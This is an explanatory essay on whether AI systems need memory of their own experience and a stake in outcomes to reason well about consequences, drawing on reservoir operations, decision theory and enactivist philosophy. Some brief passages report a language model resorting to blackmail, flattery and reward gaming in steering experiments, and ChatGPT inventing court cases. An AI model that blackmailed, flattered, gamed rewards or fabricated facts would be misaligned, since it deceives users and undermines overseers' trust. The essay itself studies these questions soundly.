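# Do learned systems need memory of their own experience and a stake in outcomes to reason well about consequences?

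## What is being asked, and what the words mean

Reasoning about consequences means working out what would follow from an action, ranking the possible results, and acting accordingly. Learned systems, whose behaviour comes mainly from training on data or rewards, now attempt all of this. The most familiar are language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Most learned systems keep no memory of their own past, and nothing that happens afterwards seems to matter to them. Philosophers, neuroscientists and AI researchers disagree about how much that limits them. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, think it limits them severely: a language model has no lived past or motives, its errors have no consequences for it, and it predicts likely words rather than making judgements. *Can AI systems have free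 will?* (2026) uses a less demanding definition of a desire, as a representation of a target state or a ranking of states. That definition has a long history in philosophy and computer science, and by it many AI systems already have desires. The dispute is over whether memory and a stake in outcomes are prerequisites for reasoning well about consequences, or design features that may help but that a designer can leave out or replace.

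### A reservoir before a storm

A water company owns a reservoir above a town, and a large storm may arrive tomorrow night. The company asks a language model whether it should open the gates today. An early release makes room for the storm's runoff and keeps the town dry, but if the storm misses, the company will have lost water that farms and households will want in August. If it holds the water and the storm hits, it may have to open the gates anyway during the storm, when a release would do the most damage.

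Real reservoir operators face this choice. Many American reservoirs still follow rules written before rain forecasts were good enough to act on. *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations*, from CW3E, a research centre at the University of California San Diego, describes releasing water before a storm and refilling afterwards. The centre and its partners have tested this practice since 2014. Wilson, Hughes and colleagues (2025) report in *A Proactive Approach for Short-Term Reservoir Operations* that it raised storage at Lake Mendocino in California by 19 percent after one winter. They also warn that a bad forecast can leave an operator worse off than no forecast.

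In this case, predicting means estimating how much rain will fall, how much of it will run off, and how high the river will stand at the town bridge under each gate setting. A system can do this without any view on whether floods are bad. *HydroAgent* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine leading language models on one part of this work, tuning the hydrologic model that the US National Weather Service uses to forecast flash floods.

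Valuing means ranking outcomes, such as deciding whether flooded streets are worse than an empty reservoir in August, and meteorology can't provide that ranking. Wilson and colleagues allow for this difference between forecasting and valuing when they say that the parties to a reservoir decision may disagree about the right model, the probabilities, or how desirable the outcomes are.

Acting means giving the order and then responding to what happens, perhaps by closing the gates again when the storm veers off. *From Rule-based to Agentic* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the nearest working analogue, in which two linked language-model agents read official rain warnings and started a city's drainage pumps before the rain arrived. In simulations of ten real storms, the agents cut the volume of flooding and sewer overflow by 69 to 91 percent compared with the existing rule, which switches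 a pump on when the water reaches a set level. A conventional optimiser with perfect rainfall forecasts did better than the agents in every storm.

Different parties can handle different parts of reasoning about consequences. In *Community HydroAgent* (2026), a language model coordinates a flood forecast, separate hydrological software does the calculation, and human forecasters review the work at fixed points. The work was also divided, without any AI, at Wivenhoe Dam on the Brisbane River in January 2011. According to the case study *Wivenhoe Dam (Australia, 2011)*, the engineers worked from a manual that had settled most of the valuing in advance. They were to keep the rural bridges open while the water was low, then protect the urban areas, and above a predicted level of 74 metres protect the dam itself with no limit on releases. Predicting was the hard part. An official inquiry later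 thought that larger releases on 9 January might have been justified, but only by relying on rain forecasts that were very uncertain at the time. Its consultant judged the flood mitigation close to optimal, even though Brisbane flooded. A bad result is therefore poor evidence that a person or machine reasoned badly.

### The expected-utility formula

Decision theorists usually write the task as a sum. The expected utility of an action *a* is

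$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

where *o* runs over the possible outcomes, *P(o | a)* is the probability of an outcome if one takes the action, and *U(o)* is a number for how good that outcome is. The rule is to choose the action with the highest total. *P* belongs to predicting and *U* to valuing. Acting begins with the choice of *a*, and most of it (the order to the gatehouse, the response when the gauges surprise everyone) lies outside the formula.

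Suppose, using invented figures, that the storm hits with probability 0.3, and that a dry town with a full reservoir is worth 100, a dry town with a water shortage 70, and a flood 0. Releasing water has an expected value of 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 70 = 79, and holding it has an expected value of 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 100 = 70, so the company should release. If a shortage is worth 50 instead, the value of releasing drops to 65 while holding stays at 70, so the company should hold. The forecast and the ranking of the outcomes are the same in both cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses an umbrella example to make the same point, that the best choice depends on the size of the gaps between outcomes as well as on their order.

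Estimating *P(o | a)* from past records can mislead. If operators have mostly opened their gates before the worst storms, open gates and flooded streets will appear together in the records, and a careless reader would conclude that releases cause floods. Causal decision theorists therefore start from the states of the world that the action cannot influence, here whether the storm comes, and add up the probabilities of the states in which the action would lead to the outcome. The figures above follow this method, since the storm has a 0.3 chance whatever the company does.

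The formula does not specify whose utility *U* is. The encyclopedia's entry states that preferences need not be selfish, and it reports the philosopher John Broome's reading, on which *U* measures what is objectively better rather than anyone's preferences. The numbers in the reservoir case could come from the town, the shareholders or a regulator, and the arithmetic would be the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an entry on rivals to expected utility theory, gives four main challenges to the theory: infinite values, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. None of the four is that the utilities must belong to whoever does the calculation.

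This does not settle the matter in favour of the stake-free view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes decision theory as a minimal account of rationality that leaves aside which desires are appropriate. Someone who thinks that valuing requires a stake can accept all of the arithmetic and still ask where *U* came from and what would make it the system's own.

### How a language model is trained and run

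Developers first train a neural network to predict text. They feed it an enormous body of writing, and at each point it produces a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters, called weights, to raise the probability of the word that did come next. A second stage trains the model on reward. The model writes whole answers or attempts whole tasks, people or automatic checks score the results, and the algorithm shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. In most deployed systems, the weights don't change after that. Each session runs the same network over the text in its context window, which is all the text the model can take into account at one time, so a new session starts with no record of earlier ones. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, calls such a model "stateless" and gives the example of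 a programming assistant that on Monday retries the fix that crashed the software on Friday. The assistant has a record of Friday only if a person or surrounding software puts one into the context window, as the memory features of commercial products now do.

### Kinds of memory

Suppose the model has advised the water company through several storms. The information it can use tonight may be in different places. Its frozen weights store what it learned in training, and it may be able to describe the 2011 Brisbane flood because its training text contained accounts of it. The context window serves as working memory and holds tonight's gauge readings, the forecast and the company's manual.

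Agent memory is a store outside the model where software saves records of past tasks and later retrieves them. An entry might read, "12 March, opened gate 2 six hours before the peak, road bridge under water by midnight." After a dozen such entries, the software may consolidate them, which means rewriting them as a shorter general lesson, such as that forecasts run low when the ground is already soaked. Du warns that repeated summarising tends to lose rare details. In this example, it could lose the record of the one night when gate 2 jammed. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half*, make the same main distinction between memory inside the model and memory in external stores.

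Du writes the behaviour of an agent with such a store roughly as

$$a_t = \pi\big(x_t,\; R(M_t, x_t),\; g_t\big)$$

Here *x* is the current input, *M* the store, *R* the step that fetches relevant records from it, *g* the current goals and *π* the model that turns these into an action. A further step then records what happened in *M*. Memory and goals are separate inputs, so an engineer can empty the store or change the goals without altering the other, which nobody can do cleanly with a person.

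Episodic memory is memory of a particular event as something that happened to oneself at a time and place, such as the engineer's memory of standing on the dam on 12 March. Du applies the term to an agent's timestamped records, while Quattrociocchi and colleagues deny that language models have any episodic memory. These claims are compatible because Du is describing what a record contains, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues are describing a rememberer's relation to their own past.

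Outcome feedback is information about how an action turned out, whoever took it. A log from someone else's reservoir could be just as informative to a model as a log from its own. It is therefore easy to credit a system's memory of its own experience with benefits that come from the feedback. An experiment that gives one agent its own history and another agent no history cannot separate the two effects, so it would need a third agent that is given someone else's history.

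### Kinds of stake

The company can give the model a score to improve, which loses points for every thousand cubic metres of water in the streets and fewer points for every thousand lost from storage. That is an assigned objective, a goal set from outside by training or by instruction, and the pump agents of Tian and colleagues had one. People can have assigned objectives too, as the engineers at Wivenhoe did in the ranking set by their manual. But with machines, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, training a system with a reward does not establish that it maximises that reward in use.

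A system has an endogenous stake in an outcome if its own continued working depends on that outcome. A dam's gate controller has such a stake if it runs on electricity from the dam's turbine, because releasing too much water would lower the reservoir below the intake and cut the controller's power. A language model in a distant data centre does not depend on the reservoir in this way. Some theorists would consider even the controller's dependence insufficient, because they look for precariousness, the condition of a system that falls apart unless it keeps acting to maintain itself. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) applies a related criterion, attributing "acquired preferences" but not "inherent values" to AI systems because, unlike organisms, they do not produce their own components.

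A stipulated stake exists only in text. For example, the company might write in the model's instructions that it will delete the model if the town floods, without intending to do so or having a mechanism for it. *Skin-in-the-Game* (Sel, Shanmugasundaram and colleagues, 2024) presents a more serious version, a framework in which a language model simulates being accountable for a decision and considers how the decision affects each group of people concerned.

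A system has a felt stake in an outcome if it would experience that outcome as good or bad for itself. The engineer whose own house stands by the river has one. Quattrociocchi and colleagues are sure that language models have no felt stakes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* analyses behaviour and leaves open whether any particular system is conscious.

### What "need" can mean

The claim that a system needs memory or a stake has three versions, which differ in strength. One version is a matter of definition. If valuing an outcome means caring about it, then a system that cares about nothing cannot value a town staying dry, even if it ranks outcomes sensibly. No experiment could show otherwise, so the only dispute is whether the definition is a good one.

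The claim may instead be that a system cannot learn to predict consequences well, such as when a river will flood, without a history of acting and seeing the results. A system that learned to predict well without that history would refute this. Even if the claim were true, a system might no longer need the history once it had learned the skill.

The claim may instead be that a system works better with memory or a stake than without one. We can test this by removing the component and measuring how much performance drops. Du reports that, on a benchmark of linked tasks spread over several sessions, agents with an active memory completed over 80 percent of the tasks, while agents that relied on a long context window alone completed about 45 percent. This large benefit makes memory a valuable design feature for such tasks but not a prerequisite, since agents without the active memory still completed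 nearly half.

Much of the public argument mixes these strengths, and the phrase "AI has no skin in the game" also mixes several subjects. It can mean that nobody can hold the system to account. Roy (2026) makes this case in *Words Without Consequence*, an essay excerpted by MIT News, arguing that penalties and lost reputation tie speech to its consequences only where there is "a continuous agent whose future can be made worse". The aftermath of Wivenhoe shows what such an agent can face. The inquiry recommended a criminal investigation of the dam's engineers, and that investigation cleared them in 2012. Flood victims won a class action against the operator, Seqwater, and two other parties in 2019, but Seqwater won its appeal in 2021. The dispute ended only in April 2022, when the High Court refused to hear the victims' challenge, as InDaily Queensland's *Dam devastation* (2022) reported.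 If a language model had recommended the dam's releases, the victims would still have sued the people and companies around it.

Other speakers mean other things by the phrase, and each meaning calls for its own evidence.

| What "no skin in the game" may mean | What would test it |
|---|---|
| Nobody can sue, fine or shame the system | Law and contracts: who pays when its advice fails |
| The system keeps running whatever happens to the town | Its engineering, and comparison with machines whose working depends on results |
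| No outcome is good or bad for it as an experience | Theories of consciousness, since no behavioural test commands general agreement |
| Its goals are not its own | Argument about what owning a goal requires |
| It reasons less well than someone with something to lose | Experiments that vary the stakes and score the answers |

A system can fit the first two rows and still do useful work. The pump agents of Tian and colleagues could not be sued and would not have stopped running if the city had flooded, yet they beat the old rule in every simulated storm. The study does not test what the last row describes, because it compared the agents only with a water-level switch and an optimiser, neither of which had anything to lose.

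## The argument that goals require something at stake for the system

Neither the agents that ran the city's drainage pumps nor the switch they replaced needed the city to stay dry. Enactivists, a school of philosophers and biologists, think this is enough to show that the agents and the switch had no goals of their own. They explain the mind as something living bodies do as they keep themselves alive, and their argument starts with metabolism, well before anything like reasoning.

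### From metabolism to norms

The argument starts from the philosopher Hans Jonas's *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). Jonas pointed out that an organism, unlike a stone, which remains the same piece of matter, lasts only by replacing its matter. It takes in food and air and expels waste, and it dies when this exchange stops. Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, quotes Jonas: "The organism has to keep going, because to be going is its very existence." Jonas used this point against engineers who described homing torpedoes as purposeful, replying that a torpedo serves a purpose without having one of its own.

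In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the term autopoiesis, from the Greek for self-production, for the process by which a system continually makes its own components and maintains the boundary between itself and its surroundings. Seth contrasts this with a car factory, which makes cars but not itself. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) explains how autopoiesis works in a cell. Metabolism makes proteins, fats and nucleic acids, which fold and assemble into working parts, such as membranes, only if the fluid inside the cell has the right composition. Keeping the fluid right takes controlled transport across the membrane, which requires a membrane and transport proteins already in place, so each process relies on the others.

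Maturana and Varela at first denied that an organism's self-production involved purpose. Varela later changed his mind, and in "Life after Kant" (2002) he and Andreas Weber argued that it gives the organism a purpose of its own. Thompson's *Life and mind* (2004) connects the same biological idea to Varela's work on conscious experience.

Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, found a gap in this reasoning. Autopoiesis is all or nothing, since a cell either goes on producing itself or does not. That makes death a limit, but it doesn't explain why scarce sugar is worse than plentiful sugar for a cell that would survive both. Di Paolo therefore added adaptivity, the capacity to register that one's condition is drifting towards the limit of survival and to act so as to reverse the drift. With this addition, and with precariousness understood as before, the argument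 has five premises:

1. A living thing exists only while it keeps producing itself, and it perishes if it stops.
2. Some events therefore help it to continue and others threaten it, so events can be good or bad for it.
3. A living thing that registers the difference and regulates itself accordingly has norms of its own.
4. A machine does not produce itself, and its standards of success come from the people who build, train or instruct it.
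5. Having goals of one's own requires norms of one's own.

It follows that a machine has no goals of its own. This conclusion doesn't settle how well the machine performs, because under premise 4 the machine has standards of success, and the only objection is to where they came from.

### Organisms, algorithms and language models

Jaeger, a biologist and philosopher, argues that organisms have a first goal that nobody assigned, staying alive, because they manufacture themselves, whereas an algorithm's goals always come from outside. He thinks this holds for language models too, although their developers impose the goal indirectly through data and a training objective.

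Jaeger's second difference is embodiment. Computer engineers separate software from hardware so that one machine can run many programs, but a cell has no such separation. The enzymes that read its genes are themselves made by reading genes, and they fold into their working shapes through physics that the genes do not specify. Jaeger does not think that putting software in a robot removes this difference, so long as the robot runs on an ordinary digital computer.

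The third difference is that an organism lives in what Jaeger calls a large world, where information is scarce, ambiguous and often misleading, and much of the work is finding out what the problem is. An algorithm has a small world of instructions and data where somebody has already defined everything.

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, examine language models in more detail. They concede that a language model comfortably counts as an agent if thinking is drawing inferences from representations, as a computational theory of mind holds. For example, it can read that rain is coming and infer that you should take an umbrella. They prefer to define an agent as something that regulates its exchanges with its surroundings to sustain itself, following norms set by what it needs to survive. Their main example is a bacterium swimming towards sugar, which meets three conditions.

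The individuality condition requires a system to produce or at least sustain itself, and so to separate itself from its surroundings. The bacterium does this by making its own membrane. A language model depends on people to maintain it, and Barandiaran and Almendros find it hard even to say what the system is. It might be the text being transformed, the fixed operations that transform it, or the hardware, which exists regardless of what runs on it or whether anything does.

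The normativity condition requires a system's standards to come from its own makeup. Sugar is good for a bacterium and poison is bad for it because of how the bacterium is built. Training a language model minimises an error score, but that score has no significance for the operations it shapes, and the model does not risk falling apart if it answers badly.

Interactional asymmetry means that the system must be the source of its own actions. Barandiaran and Almendros give the example of a nurse caring for a patient in hospital. The care serves the patient's goals, but it isn't the patient's action. A language model runs only when prompted, so it also falls short of this condition, though only partly. Software that lets a model plan, use tools and feed its output back to itself gives the model some of the initiative.

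Barandiaran and Almendros compare a bare language model to Leonard, the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and depends on notes and photographs to carry out his plans. Agent memory can help a model in the same way, but on their view it can't give the model norms, because Leonard already had his and didn't get them from the notes.

Other enactivists apply precariousness to language. People in conversation can offend, lose trust or misunderstand each other, and the conversation breaks down unless both sides keep repairing it. On this view, these risks are part of speaking, so a system that risks nothing by its words produces text without taking part in language. This claim is about what counts as taking part in language, and it gives no reason to expect the system's predictions, such as a forecast of tomorrow's river level, to be wrong.

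### What the argument predicts about performance

Jaeger lists seven marks of general intelligence and argues that algorithms can handle only three: reasoning, problem solving and learning. The other four are common sense, setting and adjusting one's own goals, coping with ambiguous or ill-defined situations, and creating new representations of knowledge. He expects that if anyone ever creates artificial general intelligence, it will come from a biological laboratory.

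This makes the theory testable, and some of the evidence has gone against it. Common sense is one of the four marks that Jaeger puts out of reach, but Barandiaran and Almendros report that language models have passed common-sense tests that researchers designed to be especially hard for them. They add that rapid progress forced the makers of ARC-AGI, a benchmark meant to measure general intelligence, to release two harder versions in 2025, ARC-AGI-2 and then ARC-AGI-3. Jaeger could reply that a test is still a small world with rules fixed in advance. But any task that anyone can score has some standard fixed in advance, so this reply would make his prediction very hard to test.

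Barandiaran and Almendros more carefully distinguish an operation, which a machine carries out, from an action, which an agent does, and they call anything that fits both descriptions a task. Opening gate 2 six hours before the flood peak is a task, and it lowers the reservoir by the same amount whether a person or a machine orders it. They explain that a system without purposes is useful for such tasks because people wrote its training text for their own purposes, and its output inherits the structure those purposes gave the text. Further training then keeps the output within limits that people find acceptable. They consider it an open empirical question whether language models can operate as if they were agents.

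They say that a language model never realises it has made a mistake unless someone prompts it to look. This is their one claim about performance, and they offer it as evidence that the model lacks norms of its own. It was a fair description of early chatbots, but later models trained by reward to reason at length often go back and correct a step unasked. These models have no metabolism either, so the lack of one was not what kept early models from correcting themselves.

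### Does self-maintenance give a system norms of its own?

The step in Premise 2 from "this would end it" to "this is bad for it" is less secure than it looks. A candle flame melts the wax and draws in the air it needs to keep burning, yet hardly anyone would say that a draught that blows it out is bad for the flame. Jaeger answers that organisms, unlike flames, use energy to build the structures that channel it. Di Paolo's criterion of adaptivity also excludes the flame, because it does nothing to avoid the draught. Both answers distinguish bacteria from candles, but neither explains why continuing to exist should be good for an organism.

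An enactivist can take "bad for it" to mean only "tends to end it". Premise 2 then holds, but it also applies to some machines. Some events would stop the gate controller that runs on electricity from the dam's own turbine, and an engineer could program it to avoid them. If "bad for it" means something more, the argument needs another account of what makes an event bad for the system. Jonas looked for one in our own experience of being alive, but that brings in felt stakes, and it is at least as doubtful that a bacterium has felt stakes as that it has goals.

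Even if premise 2 holds, self-maintenance does not determine what a living thing pursues. The biochemist Julius Adler showed in 1969 that the bacterium *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it cannot use as food. Its receptors respond to molecules of a certain shape, even ones that do nothing for its survival, because that response helped its ancestors. Jaeger himself accepts that goal-directed behaviour can result from natural selection, and that some organisms sacrifice themselves for their offspring or relatives. A bacterium's particular aims therefore also come from a process outside the individual, and history-based theories of goals build on this fact.

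Human goals are even further from metabolism. The engineers at Wivenhoe tried to keep rural bridges open because they were following a manual, and none of them would have died if a bridge had closed. Barandiaran and Almendros account for such cases by saying that a person is also a network of habits that sustains itself by being exercised, and that this identity has its own norms. One of the two writers, for example, identifies as a philosopher and so struggles to get the lines of the paper right. An engineer might care about the bridges in the same way.

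This is a plausible account of people, but it makes norms depend less on living matter. Di Paolo (2003), in *Organismically-inspired robotics*, had already suggested that a robot might conserve a way of behaving instead of a metabolism. If a self-sustaining pattern of habits is enough for norms, the argument does not rule out an artificial one, and researchers build machines with homeostasis partly to find out whether such a pattern is possible.

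Guckelsberger and Salge, in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, propose a value function for such a machine that refers to nothing but its own capacities. Empowerment measures how much an agent's choice of action makes a difference to what it senses next:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s)$$

Here *s* is the agent's present state, *A* its action, *S′* what it senses afterwards, and *I* the information, in bits, that the action carries about the result. The maximum is over all probability distributions *p(a)* on the available actions. A robot with four possible moves that lead to four distinguishable places has an empowerment of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If its battery is flat, every move leaves it where it is, so its empowerment is zero. A robot that acts to keep its empowerment high would therefore avoid a flat battery, even if no one had specified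 that a flat battery is bad.

A person still chose the formula, and for Jaeger that would make the goal a human one. But what the formula ranks highly depends on the robot's body and situation, and Guckelsberger and Salge argue that if the robot's existence is also precarious, features of its surroundings become relevant to its identity. If an outside origin disqualifies the robot's goals, it should also count against the bacterium's receptors and the engineer's training. Premise 4 also confuses where a standard came from with whose standard it is. Training can leave a model with a tendency its makers never wanted, and calling that tendency theirs explains very little.

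The enactive argument is strongest as an account of what current language models lack. They don't sustain themselves, and their operation isn't organised around doing so. The further claim that only self-maintenance could make a goal a system's own depends on premise 5, which is close to a definition. Someone can reject that definition and still accept everything in the argument's account of cells.

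### Consciousness and intelligence

Seth, a neuroscientist, uses the same biology to argue for a conclusion about consciousness. His position, biological naturalism, is that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. On his account, the brain constantly guesses the causes of its sensory signals and corrects the guesses when they fail. Some of these guesses are about the inside of the body and serve mainly to regulate it, for example by keeping blood pressure within safe limits. Seth connects them with emotion, in which things feel good or bad. Living systems have "skin in the game" at every level because even single cells must work to stay alive, and he doubts that running the same computation outside living matter would preserve the experience.

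He distinguishes intelligence, which is what a system can do, from consciousness, which is whether there is anything it is like to be that system. "Nothing gets wet in a weather forecasting computer," he writes, because a real rainstorm requires water. Playing chess requires only the right moves, so a good enough simulation of a chess player does play chess. Flood forecasting likewise requires only the right output, so a computer can give the water company a correct forecast for the town bridge without reproducing the flood.

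Seth suggests that some forms of intelligence may depend on biological organisation that no computer can imitate closely enough, and that consciousness may turn out to be useful or even necessary for some of them. He does not identify a task that would reveal such a dependence. His one example linking feeling to consequences is regret, which, unlike mere disappointment, plausibly requires a creature to be able to reason about what its actions lead to and to decide between plans. The example leaves open whether reasoning about consequences also requires regret.

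Many philosophers and AI researchers hold that the right computations are enough for consciousness. If they are right, Seth's conclusion fails, as he acknowledges, but his point about chess still holds.

### Character, responsibility and norms

Three papers from 2026 deny that language models have some further standing, and they differ over whether a stake is what is missing.

*Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) argues that a system must have something at stake for itself to have character, meaning stable emotional dispositions such as courage. Zare starts from experiments in which researchers altered the internal representations of emotion concepts in the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. This changed how often the model resorted to blackmail, flattered users or gamed its reward. Zare accepts that the model has emotions in a functional sense but denies that it has character.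 On Zare's account, character requires internal variables on which the system's continued working depends, a history that accumulates, and a model of itself that ties this history to lasting values.

One objection is that a system wouldn't need a battery if a written report of low charge could redirect its attention and plans. Zare replies that a system can ignore a sentence, contradict it or have it overwritten by a later instruction, but can do none of this with a flat battery. A text-based loop that constrained the system as firmly would also qualify as a stake. This reply is a good account of the difference between a stipulated and an endogenous stake, and it doesn't require living tissue.

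Zare, who writes that continuity without stakes "yields a database", sets an equally strict standard for memory. A model that consults a log does not yet have a history of its own. Evidence of such a history would have to show that retrieved records lastingly change the system's evaluations, and that the system distinguishes events it caused from events it only read about.

This argument does not establish that a system without character must choose badly. The experiments Zare builds on suggest otherwise, because representations of emotion changed what the model did even though, by Zare's own account, it had no endogenous stake. Zare also warns that having a stake does not guarantee good values, and that a self-preserving system can be dangerous.

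*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) is about moral responsibility. Keshet argues that a responsible agent must be able to take an action as its own and answer for it, which requires that its thoughts mean something to it. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is malfunctioning, whereas a person who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard is mistaken. Keshet considers language models to be like the thermometer, because they draw each next word at random from a set of probabilities and a random draw doesn't commit anyone to anything. Keshet does not list endogenous stakes among the conditions for responsibility. The weakest step is the claim that a language model's states mean nothing to the model. It relies on older arguments by the philosopher John Searle and the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad that shuffling symbols cannot produce meaning, which have never been accepted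 by those who think that meaning depends on the role a state plays in a system. Even if Keshet is right, a system whose states mean nothing to it can still be accurate, as a thermometer can.

Sarma (2026) argues in *Agency and Architectural Limits* that a system is governed by norms only if it treats some boundaries as impossible to trade away and can halt when one is threatened. Sarma's example is an aircraft in a storm with contradictory instruments. The autopilot keeps computing the best course from bad data, while the pilot stops trusting the computation because continuing on contradictory readings is impermissible, however well that option scores. The two conditions apply to any biological, artificial or institutional system, and neither involves survival.

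Sarma holds that language models trained on human ratings cannot meet these requirements, because the training reduces every value to a single reward number. But a model trained on a reward need not maximise it in use, and an engineer could add a separate cut-out that stops the gates whenever the gauges disagree. Sarma would call the cut-out a rule, which works only in the cases someone foresaw, whereas a norm also applies to unforeseen cases.

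Sarma does make a claim about competence, that invented facts and flattery are structural features of such systems and not correctable bugs. One of the examples is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which lawyers filed a brief full of court cases that ChatGPT had made up and then told them were real. The claim can be tested. If developers get the rate of invention close to zero with the same kind of training, the failures were not structural.

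### Caring about the world

A separate argument is based on commitment rather than metabolism. The American philosopher John Haugeland wrote in "Understanding Natural Language" (1979) that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". He thought that following an ordinary story requires a sense of what people have to lose, such as their pride or a friendship. In later work he applied the idea to knowledge. A scientist who gets an impossible result can't just record it and has to find out whether the instrument, the theory or the whole line of research is at fault. She does this because she is committed to getting what she is studying right.

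Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, developed this argument in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He called what computers do reckoning, including calculation, classification and prediction at a very high level. By judgment he meant thinking in which the thinker takes responsibility for getting the world right. Someone with judgment knows that a record of a river is different from the river itself, and cares when the two do not match. Smith thought that the AI systems of his time lacked judgment and that more reckoning would not produce it, but he did not think that only living things could ever have it.

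Suppose that on the night of the storm the gauge at the town bridge shows the river falling, while two gauges upstream show it rising fast. A system that only reckons might average the three readings and keep releasing water. An engineer with judgment would refuse to accept readings that can't all be right and would send someone to the bridge, where a tree has knocked the gauge loose. Haugeland and Smith bear more directly on competence than the argument from metabolism does, because they give a reason to expect that a system without commitment will fail when its data go wrong in a way nobody planned for.

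But the engineer acts well by noticing the conflict, doubting the instrument and asking for a look at the river. Developers can describe these actions, train a system to do all of them, and reward it for doing them in unfamiliar cases. Defenders of Smith will expect the trained system to fail in some cases. They may be right, and developers could test this by planting new kinds of fault in the gauges and counting how many the system catches. If it caught as many as the engineer, Smith could still say that it didn't care about the river, but he could no longer claim that this made the town less safe.

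### The sense-making dilemma

Enactivists use the term "sense-making" for the way a living being finds things significant in light of its own needs, as a bacterium does with the sugar it feeds on. Many of them expected that no system without sense-making would ever handle language well. *Sense-Making Reconsidered* argues that language models challenge this view, because either they make sense of things without a living body or competence in language does not require sense-making. The paper criticizes Adam Frank, Evan Thompson and Marcelo Gleiser, who maintained in 2024 that no AI system comes close to grasping relevance. It objects that much of the support for their position came from past failures of AI, and that language models have since overcome the problem of common-sense knowledge in practice.

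*Sense-Making Reconsidered* accepts that language models are a new, non-biological kind of sense-maker with a technological embodiment. Enactivists would then have to work out which features of sense-making are universal and which belong only to organic life. This view keeps the link between competence and sense-making but undermines the argument from metabolism. If a system that neither produces itself nor risks perishing can make sense of the world, then precariousness is not necessary for sense-making. Inferring sense-making from good performance also assumes the disputed link between the two.

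Barandiaran and Almendros take the opposite course, describing ChatGPT as a "library-that-talks", an automaton that converses competently but has no agency. *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*, by Durt, Froese and Fuchs, ties the abilities of language models to patterns in how people use language, which could explain that competence. On this reply, sense-making was necessary, but the people who wrote the training text did it. A language model can advise on floods because people have lived through them and written about it. The reply suggests that a model should be weakest on subjects people have written little about. This prediction is about the model's data and would hold whether or not the model had a stake in outcomes.

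*Sense-Making Reconsidered* objects that such a clean split between competence and sense-making threatens the claim that human cognition is bound up with lived experience. The split is a threat only if the claim means that there is no other way to do what people do. An enactivist can hold that people understand a flood warning through having bodies that can drown, and that a machine arrives at an equally good warning by other means. But someone who holds both views can't also hold that a system with nothing at stake must, for that reason, predict or plan badly.

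## The argument that memory and stake are design choices

People often work out consequences in which they have no stake, and those who regard memory and stake as design choices start from such cases. A lawyer, for example, can tell a client how a trial would probably turn out without wanting a particular outcome for herself.

### Reasoning for someone else's ends

Suppose the other side offers the client £50,000 to settle, and the lawyer thinks a trial has a 60 percent chance of winning £100,000 and otherwise brings nothing. The trial is worth £60,000 on average, so a client with savings might refuse the offer. A client who will lose her house without £50,000 should accept it. The lawyer gives both clients the same forecast, which is *P* in the expected-utility formula, and each client decides how much each outcome matters to her, which is *U*. Doctors do the same when they tell a patient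 how likely an operation is to lengthen his life and how likely it is to leave him in pain, and then let him choose.

One objection is that lawyers and doctors have goals of their own beyond serving clients and patients. A lawyer wants her fee and a good reputation, and she knows what losing a house means because she lives in one. Her example shows that someone with a stake in many things can use her skill for other people's purposes, but not that a system with no stake in anything could have that skill.

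Part of the reply is that the lawyer's own goals explain why she shows up and checks her figures, but they should not influence her forecast. If she earns more from a trial than from a settlement, she may overstate the chance of winning. Something else has to make a machine's work careful, and training and checking may do that.

Every action has endless consequences, so an adviser faces the harder problem of choosing which ones to work out. A good lawyer asks about the house because she knows that people mind losing one. Useful prediction therefore depends on some ranking of outcomes, but the lawyer needs the client's ranking and can know it without sharing it. A language model has to learn what matters to people from its training text and by asking questions. If it gets this wrong, its forecasts may be accurate but irrelevant.

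### Hume, Smith and the disinterested judge

David Hume made the classic case for separating reason from desire in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He argued that reason discovers what is true, including what causes what, but that these discoveries move us to act only if we already want or fear something. This is why he called reason "the slave of the passions", which for him included calm ones such as kindness to children. He added that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. That preference may be monstrous, but a person can hold it without being mistaken about any fact.

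Hume supports the stake-free view only in part. On his account, action requires passion but prediction does not, and he remarked that we would take no interest in causes and effects if we were indifferent to both. A person without passions would therefore never begin to inquire. A language model doesn't need a motive to begin, because its developers and users start it. Whether an assigned objective can take the place of a passion depends on whether a passion has to be felt.

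Adam Smith, Hume's friend, was more concerned with how our own interests distort our judgment. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) he compared the distortion to eyesight. From his desk, a landscape of woods and mountains looked no bigger than the small window beside him, and he could compare the true sizes of the two only by imagining himself somewhere else. In the same way, he thought, a humane European would sleep soundly after hearing that an earthquake had swallowed China, but would lie awake if he knew he would lose his little finger the next day. Smith's remedy was to look at the matter as an impartial spectator with no particular connection to either side would.

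Courts apply the same idea. American federal law bars judges from cases in which they have a financial interest, however small, and few people would expect a judge to decide better because she owned shares in the defendant. Owning neither a house by the river nor a field may likewise help a language model weigh the town's interests against the farmers'.

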